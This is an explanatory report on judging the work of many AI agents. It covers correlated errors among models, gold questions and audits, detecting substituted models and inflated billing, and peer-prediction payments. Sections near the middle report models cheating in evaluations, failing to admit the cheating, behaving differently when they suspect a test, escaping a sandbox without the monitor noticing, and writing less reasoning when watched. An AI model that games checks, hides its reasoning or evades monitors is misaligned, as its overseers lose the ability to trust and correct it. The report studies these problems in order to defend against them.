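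This pattern also holds for more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

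Shared mistakes make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and lawyers and checked by experts. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the panel explain only part of the gap. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and if their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

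Human crowds share mistakes too, but apparently fewer. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. That research is from 2014 and presumably used other questions, so the comparison is loose. Kohli (2026) makes a closer comparison in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged how short texts relate, on three sets of 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while human panels on the same items were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing ten labels per item and treating the people as interchangeable. The comparison also favours people, because Kohli used the majority of the 100 human labels as the correct answer.

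Kohli's results also show that a unanimous vote can be unreliable. In the first set, the nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent judges of the same accuracy, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. A firm that accepted every unanimous answer and sent only the disputed contracts to its lawyer would miss these mistakes.

### Asking one model many times

Running the same agent thirty times is cheaper than finding thirty different agents. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much this helps with rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They measured errors in powers of ten and split the error of answer $k$ to question $j$ into three parts:

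$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the further error it makes every time on question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the variation from one answer to the next. Averaging several answers to the same question shrinks only $u_{jk}$.

The leftover errors $u_{jk}$ of two answers to the same question were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, the total errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because both included the same shared error $c_j$. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to $30/(1+29\times0.906)=1.1$ independent answers. For the median model, averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

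An agent's repeated answers to the same item are nearly independent. But conditional independence requires them to be independent given only the correct answer, and they are far from independent in that sense when items vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on one contract and 40% of the time on another, because the second has a misleading clause. The majority of 25 attempts is right 85% of the time on the first contract and 15% of the time on the second. In a batch with equal numbers of both kinds, the majority is right half the time, the same as a single attempt.

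Repetition works when most mistakes are slips that change from one attempt to the next. In the study, averaging repeated answers reduced one model's error by 22% on a small set of questions about the number of objects in a container, where its answers varied more. Errors also overlapped little in the experiment described in the section on splitting jobs, which divided a task into a million very simple steps. Adding variation artificially is no substitute for this. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of their average changed by at most about 1%. All of their models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so the 1.7% figure may not hold for a current leading model.

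### Why the mistakes coincide

Shared training is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or the same basic architecture. Spiro found that the models overestimated the chance of "yes" on largely the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models picked up the bias from human writing, but with only five topics, the overlap could easily be coincidence. Hossain and colleagues studied one late stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. When they applied a version of it to three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this stage alone probably doesn't explain why leading models make the same mistakes.

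Judges may make the same mistakes because some items would mislead any reader. Kohli tested this explanation by grouping items according to how much the human labellers disagreed, then simulating independent judges with the real judges' error rates in each group. In the first set, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of labellers agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges. But human disagreement doesn't capture everything that makes an item hard for a model, since a clause can be clear to lawyers and still mislead every model.

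The answer key may also be wrong, in which case models that answer correctly are marked wrong. Manrique and colleagues found that one of their hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their answers as possible errors, but removing them barely changed the result. Errors in the key matter more when the models are good, because the models then make few real mistakes. Suppose two judges make unrelated mistakes and each scores 92%. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.32. Some of the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured could therefore come from the key. They tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but the judges in that test were much weaker.

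Agents can also fail together because they all lack the same information. Several of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a resolution that none of the models had been given, or to a ruling too recent to be in their training data. In the contract review, five agents from five operators might all read the same bad scan. They might also all hire the same text-recognition agent, and the requester would have no way to tell.

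Finally, agents that see each other's answers may follow them. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones had written. The agents ran on the same model but had different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. Changing only the order moved the approval rate by at least 28 percentage points for the smallest model and at least 14 for a large one, and the rate was lowest when the risk manager went first. With the large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time. Later agents corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors with those models, compared with about 20% with the small ones. Agents that run on one model would often agree anyway, so the effect of order is better evidence than the agreement rate that they follow each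 other.

Discussion after a first independent answer doesn't seem to help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič showed agents their teammates' estimates and let them revise twice, the spread within teams fell by 93%, but the errors a model makes every time it answers a question barely changed. The closer agreement made the agents look more certain without making them more accurate. Agents that reread only their own answers improved just as much.

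Herding is the easiest cause to remove, since the orchestrator can collect every worker's answer before showing any to the other workers. In the loan experiment, independent answers eliminated the effect of order. They didn't guarantee a good decision, because the smallest model approved about 98% of applicants when it combined the four answers as judge. Deliberate coordination between operators, covered in a later section, is harder to prevent.

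### Mixing developers

The usual advice is to hire agents that run on different developers' models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models from nine developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured them among 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked data about online products. The table compares these results with those of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues.

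| Measurement | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, first set | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Using models from different developers usually reduces shared mistakes a little. Only *SynthAVE* found a large difference. Its panel of 21 judges was more accurate than any single member, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors were all pairs from different developers.

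Mixing strong and weak models produced more variety. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.4, so a higher effective number didn't make up for including less accurate voters.

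Even well-chosen panels often gain little over their best member. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly, while the best single model answered 88.3% correctly at about a tenth of the cost. The best possible four-model committee reached 89.4% at about three times the price of the single model. *BioEVAL* (2026) found a five-model committee that scored 92.5% on bioengineering questions, compared with 90.0% for the best model. The four-model and five-model committees were selected for their scores on the same questions used to report their accuracy, so a requester choosing a committee in advance would probably do worse.

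If every agent is wrong on the same items, and these make up a share $\beta$ of the total, then any method that picks one of the agents' answers can also be right on at most $1-\beta$ of the items. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, so $\beta$ was 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models were a little over 2%.

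Correlations between pairs of agents may not show how often the majority is wrong, because they don't show whether different pairs fail on the same tasks. Suppose three agents read four contracts and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three fail on contract 1, and each fails alone on one of the others. Any two agents then have a correlation of zero, and the majority is wrong on one contract. In another case, nobody fails on contract 1, and a different pair fails on each of the others. The correlations are still zero, but the majority is wrong on three contracts.

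### Modelling the dependence

A requester can also keep the same agents and change how it counts their votes. In the example with three copies, the two better agents agree with each other 82% of the time but with the copies only 74% of the time. If the requester treats the copies as one agent and applies the three-agent calculation from the previous section, it recovers the true accuracies:

$$(2p_{\text{good}}-1)^2=\frac{0.64\times0.48}{0.48}=0.64,\qquad (2p_{\text{copy}}-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.48}{0.64}=0.36,$$

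which gives 90% and 80%, assuming that the agents are better than chance.

Real overlap is partial, so a method has to estimate how much each pair has in common. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. With $J_k=1$ for a "yes" from judge $k$ and 0 for a "no", the probability of a set of votes when the correct answer is $y$ is proportional to

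$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_k h_k^{(y)}J_k+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Bigr).$$

The number $h_k$ reflects how readily judge $k$ says yes, and $W_{jk}$ how strongly judges $j$ and $k$ tend to say yes together beyond what the correct answer explains. If every $W$ is zero, the judges are independent given the correct answer. If the $W$s are the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the judges' tendency to agree. If the $W$s differ, the best rule also depends on which judges said yes together.

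The researchers tried this with six models as judges on three tasks, estimating the numbers from 1,000 to 3,000 items without known answers. The full Ising model was right on 90% of items when judging whether a passage answers a question, 79% when spotting toxic comments and 68% when checking summaries. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right on 82%, 72% and 61%. These are large gains, but the method needs plenty of data because it has many numbers to estimate. Six judges require 21 for each possible correct answer, and fifty would require 1,275.

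Other attempts have had less success. Kohli used known answers to choose weights that minimise correlated error. These weights closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Hossain and colleagues used 100 known answers per dataset to choose between majority voting and three alternatives, and the procedure chose majority voting for each of eight collections of factual claims. Modelling dependence is most promising for a stable group of agents with a long shared record, which an open market may not provide. It also can't correct a unanimous wrong answer if the votes look the same as they do when the agents are right.

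### Checking against other evidence

For those items, the requester needs evidence that doesn't come from another model reading the same text. If the agents say that a contract renewed last year, the firm's payment records should show a charge after the renewal date. A program can check that a clause the agent quotes is in the contract, although the agent may still have misread it. *From Small to Large* recommends using additional models for verification rather than voting, and Manrique and colleagues recommend giving models access to authoritative legal sources. Neither paper measured how much its recommendation would help.

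A check can catch mistakes the agents share even if it is less accurate than they are. Suppose all the agents are wrong about the same 500 of the 10,000 contracts, and a comparison with payment records gives the right answer 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. The comparison will flag 400 of the 500 contracts the agents got wrong, along with 1,900 of the 9,500 they got right. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of these 2,300 contracts would need about 380 hours to review them and find the 400 mistakes. Using another agent that made the same mistakes as the others would cost less but find none of them.

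## Detecting low effort with known answers and audits

A lawyer's time is the expensive part of any such check, so the requester can have a lawyer review a small sample of the work and rely on the threat of a penalty to keep workers honest on the rest. The threat is necessary because a worker paid a fixed price per piece profits more by spending less on each one. Suppose an operator earns 10 cents per contract, and a full reading costs 3 cents in computing while a skim costs 1 cent. Skimming saves the operator 2 cents per contract, or $200 over the whole job, and the requester receives the same kind of table either way.

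### Gold questions and attention checks

Requesters on crowdsourcing sites developed several kinds of check. A gold question is a task whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with the others. In the contract review, a lawyer would read some contracts in advance and the orchestrator would send them out among the rest. An attention check tests only whether the worker is reading. For example, the instructions in a survey question may tell people to ignore the question and tick a particular box. In a spot audit, the requester checks some of the answers after delivery. Workers who fail a check may lose their pay for the item or for the whole batch. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which many requesters use to decide who may take their tasks.

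Questions with checkable answers can greatly reduce low-effort work. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies with Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh asked workers to rate Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. About 49% of the suggestions were empty, uninformative or copied. The share fell to 2.5% when workers first had to answer checkable questions, such as how many images the article had. Fear of rejection may explain only part of the drop, because a worker who has counted an article's images has already looked through it.

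Workers also got used to the checks. Hauser and Schwarz found in *Attentive Turkers* (2016) that Mechanical Turk workers passed attention checks more often than college students, even when the checks had an unfamiliar design. Perhaps the workers had learned to read instructions carefully, but people who read closely only where they expect a check would score just as well. Gold questions have a different weakness. Known answers are expensive, so requesters reuse the questions, and Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that workers who share information can identify the repeated ones. Oleson and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy in *Programmatic Gold* (2011), generating new gold questions automatically by planting known errors in correct data.

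Attention checks are close to useless against AI agents. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a survey-taking program on a language model, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. An agent can follow an odd instruction in a contract and still misread the renewal clause. Gold questions, which have known answers, remain useful because they test the work itself.

### How large the penalty has to be

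Let $s$ be what a worker saves per item through low effort, $g$ the share of items that are gold questions, $q$ the chance that low effort leads to a wrong answer on a gold question, and $L$ what the worker loses when that happens. On any item, a worker who skims has a chance $g$ of meeting a gold question and then a chance $q$ of failing it. The expected loss per item is therefore $gqL$, and honest work pays if

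$$gqL > s.$$

With a saving of 2 cents, 5% gold questions and a 10% chance of failing one, $L$ must exceed $0.02/(0.05\times0.10)=\$4$. The operator earns that much from 40 contracts, so refusing to pay for the one wrong answer would hardly deter anyone.

Now suppose that a better cheap model comes out, and skimming leads to a wrong answer only 1% of the time. The saving is still 2 cents, but $L$ must now exceed $40. The requester could withhold the $50 pay for a whole batch of 500 contracts. An agent that skims has a 22% chance of failing at least one of the batch's 25 gold questions, so its operator would save $10 and lose about $11 on average, which is barely enough to deter skimming. If the requester pays for each call separately, there is no batch payment to withhold, and $L$ has to come from lost future work or a deposit, which a later section covers.

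Low effort therefore becomes harder to deter as cheap agents improve. This may not cost the requester much. If an agent skims 10,000 contracts and gets 1% wrong, it makes 100 mistakes. If a full reading would have avoided them all, the extra 2 cents per contract is worth paying only if a mistake costs the requester more than $2. Someone labelling holiday photographs should probably buy the cheap service at a lower price. But if an overlooked renewal costs the firm $2,000, the operator saves $200 by skimming and the firm loses $200,000. The size of the loss doesn't make skimming easier to detect, because that depends on how often it causes mistakes.

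If a requester hires five agents for a vote and their operators all quietly switch to the same cheap model, each agent could still pass the gold questions easily, but their votes would no longer correct each other's mistakes.

The 1% error rate must also be representative of the whole job. If the lawyer chose short, clear contracts for the gold questions because they were quick to read, an agent could be wrong on 1% of those and 10% of the others. Choosing the gold contracts at random from the whole job avoids this.

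### Careful workers who fail

Careful workers get some gold questions wrong too. If $h$ is their error rate, low effort adds only $q-h$ to the chance of failing, and the condition becomes

$$g(q-h)L > s.$$

Suppose careful agents are wrong 2% of the time and skimming agents 3%. Then $L$ must again exceed $40, and an honest operator loses an average of 4 cents per contract in penalties ($0.05\times0.02\times\$40$). That is 40% of its pay and more than a full reading costs. Honest operators would have to raise their prices or leave, and the requester might be left mainly with operators who evade the checks.

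The usual remedy is to allow a mistake or two. The table shows how likely each kind of agent is to be penalized in a batch with 25 gold questions.

| Penalty after | Careful agent (2% wrong) | Skimming agent (10% wrong) | Better skimming agent (3% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong answer | 40% | 93% | 53% |
| 2 wrong answers | 9% | 73% | 17% |
| 3 wrong answers | 1% | 46% | 4% |

Two wrong answers would be a reasonable threshold for detecting the agent that is wrong 10% of the time, but no threshold works well for the more accurate one. To tell a 10% error rate from a 2% one, with at most a 5% chance of a mistake in either direction, the requester needs about 90 gold questions, or 15 hours of the lawyer's time. Telling 3% from 2% takes about 2,600 gold questions, or more than 430 hours.

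Some failures on gold questions are the requester's fault, because the lawyer misread the contract or the clause is ambiguous. Operators should be able to contest a penalty by pointing to the clause that supports their agent's answer. Appeals take more of the lawyer's time, but each successful one removes a bad gold question.

### Cheaper models and inflated bills

Operators, and the companies that host models for them, can run a cheaper model than they promised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms of substitution, including a smaller model from the same family and a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing. Some substitutions are innocent, such as moving requests to a less busy model at peak times.

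It is unclear how common this is. The best early evidence comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta published. Eleven of the services produced a measurably different distribution of answers. But Cai and colleagues warn that software differences can cause this even if the provider is honest.

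Cai and colleagues tested the main ways to detect a substitution:

| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise each model's writing | Text only | About 98% accurate between different models in earlier work, but no better than chance at spotting quantised copies |
| Asking the model what it is | Text only | Models usually named their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or precision were right |
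| Statistical comparison of many answers | Text and a trusted copy of the model | No better than chance once the provider substituted only 20% of the answers |
| Standard benchmarks | Text only | A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on exam questions and its quantised copy 77.8% |
| Comparing the probabilities the model gives each word | Probabilities from the provider and a trusted copy | The most sensitive software method, but the numbers vary with hardware and few providers release them in full |
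| Trusted hardware that certifies which program is running | The provider's cooperation | The strongest guarantee, with under 3% less throughput on a busy server |

A provider can also defeat benchmarks and identity questions by recognising them and sending only those requests to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably catches a determined provider.

On the benchmarks that Cai and colleagues ran, replacing a large model with a quantised copy seems to do little harm. The smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 62.8% on the exam questions, so a provider that used it for every request would be easy to catch. As with skimming, the hardest substitutions to detect tend to be those that change the answers least, but the requester still pays full price for a cheaper model.

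Overbilling is different because it may not affect the answers. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Many reasoning models write long notes before they answer, and the provider bills for these notes without showing them. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, point out that the customer cannot detect an inflated count from the output. A requester can avoid the problem by paying a fixed price per contract, but this brings back the incentive to skim.

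Guo and colleagues propose random audits backed by cryptographic proof. The provider first publishes a sealed fingerprint of the model it claims to use. While answering each request, it seals a record of the scores the model gave to possible next words. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers. The proof shows how far the sealed scores are from those of the claimed model at full precision. Small differences are normal because the same model's scores vary slightly across hardware. The differences are much larger if the provider substitutes another model, and more widely spread if it quantises the model excessively. The method treats inflated token counts as extra steps that the claimed model would not have taken.

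The number of audits depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how many requests it handles. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test recognises only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and the auditor needs

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx 3{,}000$$

audits for a 95% chance of success. This is trivial for a company that answers billions of requests a day, and Guo and colleagues' prototype reduced throughput by about 1% or less. It would be a heavy burden for a small operator that reads 500 contracts, although a more sensitive test would need far fewer audits. The method also requires the provider to take part, and it fails if the provider can tell the auditor's requests from everyone else's.

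Another approach, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, marks the short reasoning summaries that many models show beside their answers. An auditor gives each model a secret list of words, and a small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor then counts them. The method reliably detected when a model of a different family or size had been substituted, with few false alarms, but it became unreliable when another program heavily rewrote the summaries. It also verifies only the summary, so a provider that generates answers and summaries separately could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

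A requester could instead ignore which model ran and pay for the quality of the output. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a system for DGrid AI, a company that works on networks of independently run models. Small scoring programs grade each answer out of 10, and the worker's pay rises with the grade and falls with the computing cost. On certain tasks, some of these programs gave better answers lower grades. The system also pays the graders for agreeing with each other, an approach the next section examines.

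### Shortcuts that satisfy the check

A model can also cut corners even when its operator has paid for the right model and wants careful work. If the orchestrator accepts any answer that quotes a clause, an agent might search for the word "renew", quote the first sentence that contains it and miss the later amendment that cancels it. Its answer would pass the check but could be wrong.

Language models do take shortcuts of this sort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for them in tests where models had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task or against its rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed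 the testing software for the code. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, described in a later section, was far more serious.

There was no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. AISI takes this to mean that the details of training matter more than capability, so a requester can't avoid shortcuts just by paying for a better model. These were hacking tasks, where looking for a way around obstacles is part of the job, so the rates may be quite different for contract review.

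Asking the agent afterwards is an unreliable check. The models didn't always admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI had another language model review the full record of each attempt, and treats the resulting figures as minimums because the reviewer may have missed some cases.

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever saves the 2 cents also bears the loss. This is true when an operator substitutes a cheaper model, but when the model itself takes a shortcut, the operator may save nothing. A penalty can still give the operator a reason to choose a more careful model. When the model takes the shortcut, the requester uses gold questions mainly to measure how often the agent is wrong, and the measurement is accurate only if the agent treats them like any other work.

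### When an agent suspects a test

In December 2026, AISI published results on how well monitoring programs can catch AI agents that misbehave. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

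Cheaper models may have the same ability. In June 2026, the research lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow (2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

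Suspicion alone doesn't make a spot check useless. An agent that suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary jobs as well, and worked carefully whenever it did, would be an excellent contract reviewer. The requester has a problem only if the agent can tell gold questions from ordinary work and handles them differently. If an agent recognises a share $t$ of the gold questions and does those properly, the condition for deterring low effort becomes

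$$g(1-t)qL>s.$$

If an agent recognises 90% of the known-answer tasks, the necessary penalty rises tenfold, from $4 to $40 in the first example and from $40 to $400 in the second.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of a test designed to tempt models into cheating. When the instructions included a line saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. A requester who announced its checks in this way would underestimate the rate of shortcuts by a factor of about five. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one test environment, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

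In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Agents did much better when told correctly what the evaluation was measuring, and much worse when the description was wrong. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect from agents that behave well only when watched.

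These findings are compatible, because the line that changed Fable's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. They suggest that requesters should worry less about an agent suspecting a test than about it guessing what the test rewards. An agent can easily guess this in contract review, because the gold questions are the same as all the others.

Anthropic has looked for this effect inside its models. Reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal activity judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says very little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A requester needs that information to correct its own test results.

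Reading the agent's trace helps, but less than it used to. AISI told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The model, which AISI tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. OpenAI has found that agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching, so requesters who announce they will read the traces may find less in them.

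Auditing real work after delivery avoids much of the recognition problem. The requester waits for all 10,000 answers, draws some at random and gives those contracts to the lawyer. The agent can't pick out the audited contracts while it works, because the requester hasn't chosen them yet. The audit also counts every mistake in the sample that the lawyer can recognise, whether it came from a cheaper model, a shortcut or an honest misreading. If the lawyer checks 300 answers and finds no mistakes, the requester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, since an agent with a 1% error rate would pass only 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}=0.049$). Checking 300 contracts takes the lawyer 50 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 10,000. However, the lawyer's answers can be used for only one audit, and the operator isn't paid until the lawyer has finished.

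## Scoring workers against each other without an answer key

Each contract takes a lawyer ten minutes to audit, while the requester has already paid for the other agents' answers. Peer prediction means paying workers based on a statistical comparison of their answers with other workers', without ground truth. Economists developed it for product reviews and surveys, where there may be no correct answer to look up. In the contract review, correct answers exist but cost too much to obtain, so the requester is in a similar position.

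### Paying for agreement

Suppose the orchestrator sends each contract to two agents and gives each agent's operator one point if the answers match. Two careful agents will often match, but two that always answer "yes" will match every time.

Paying for agreement also gives an operator a reason to change careful answers. Suppose 90% of the contracts renew, each agent is right 80% of the time whether or not a contract renews, and the agents' mistakes are conditionally independent. An agent reads a contract and concludes that it doesn't renew. Renewal is so common that the contract still has a 69% chance of renewing, and a second agent reading it has a 62% chance of answering "yes". The operator therefore earns more by changing every "no" to a "yes", and the requester loses the "no" answers, which it needed most.

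Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, removed this temptation by paying for prediction. The orchestrator uses the first agent's answer to work out how likely the second agent is to say "yes", then pays the first operator according to how good the forecast was. In the example, the forecast is 78.4% after a "yes" and 61.5% after a "no". One suitable payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second agent's actual answer. If the first agent has read "no", its operator can expect

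$$0.615\ln 0.615+0.385\ln 0.385=-0.67$$

from reporting "no", and

$$0.615\ln 0.784+0.385\ln 0.216=-0.74$$

from reporting "yes". Honesty now pays better. The requester can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them to cover the cost of careful reading.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no worker can gain by misreporting while the others report honestly. They assume that the requester knows how common each answer is and how accurate the workers are, and that the workers hold the same beliefs. Mistakes must be conditionally independent, and what a worker sees must help predict what its peer reports. The last condition is easy to violate by accident. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), a team of AI agents designed incentives for honest grading at universities. Its reviewing agent rejected a peer-prediction scheme because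 the score didn't depend on what the grader had seen, so always giving the same grade would have scored at least as well as grading honestly.

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium. If both agents in the example always answer "yes", each earns $\ln 0.784=-0.24$ per contract, compared with an average of $-0.56$ when both are honest. Neither operator can gain by changing strategy if the other doesn't. This kind of equilibrium is called uninformative because the answers don't depend on the contracts.

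### Asking for a prediction as well

The requester may not know how common each answer is. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the need to know this by setting pay with the idea behind "surprisingly popular" voting. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

The method works because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. In the contract example, an agent that has read "no" expects 38% of the others to say "no", while an agent that has read "yes" expects 22%. With a very large crowd, an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. If the contract doesn't renew, 80% of agents say "no" and the average prediction is 34%, so "no" scores 0.85. If it does renew, 20% say "no" and the average prediction is 24%, so "no" scores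 −0.19. An agent that has read "no" can expect a score of 0.13 for reporting it and −0.31 for reporting "yes", even though "yes" is the more probable answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Prelec's proof needs a very large number of respondents, far more than five agents per contract. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that this version gives its highest reward when everyone reports the same thing. Predictions are also awkward to collect from people, who are poor at probabilities. That should be less of an obstacle for AI agents, which can add a percentage to each answer with almost no extra computation.

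### Comparing answers on different contracts

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to score yes-or-no questions so that workers gain nothing by always giving the same answer. Each worker has to do several items but doesn't have to make any predictions.

1. The orchestrator picks a contract that both agents have read. Each operator earns a point if the answers match.
2. It then picks one other contract that the first agent read and a different one that the second agent read. Each operator loses a point if those two answers match.

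The deduction removes the agreement expected just from how often each agent says "yes". Suppose half of the contracts renew, and each agent is right 80% of the time with independent mistakes. On a shared contract, they match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. On two different contracts, they match half the time. Each operator therefore earns $0.68-0.50=0.18$ points on average. If both agents always say "yes", they match on everything, and each operator earns $1-1=0$. An agent that tosses a coin also earns 0 on average, as does one that reads carefully when the other agent doesn't.

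In general, if a share $\pi$ of the contracts renew and the agents' accuracies are $p$ and $q$, the average payment is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

When $\pi$ is 90%, two agents that are right 80% of the time earn only 0.065. The requester can multiply the payments to compensate, but this is expensive when the cheap model is good. If half of the contracts renew, the peer is always right, and skimming raises an agent's error rate from zero to 1%, the operator loses only 0.01 points per contract by skimming. A point would then have to be worth more than $2 to outweigh a saving of 2 cents.

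Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that workers can't tell which items count towards which comparison and don't know who their peers are, which rules out collusion. They also assume that a worker who makes no effort learns nothing about the item.

Questions with more than two answers need a different rule. Suppose agents sort annual fees into five bands, and two agents reading the same messy table often land in neighbouring bands. If only exact matches pay, both operators can earn more by reporting two neighbouring bands as one. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, therefore look at how often each pair of answers occurs together:

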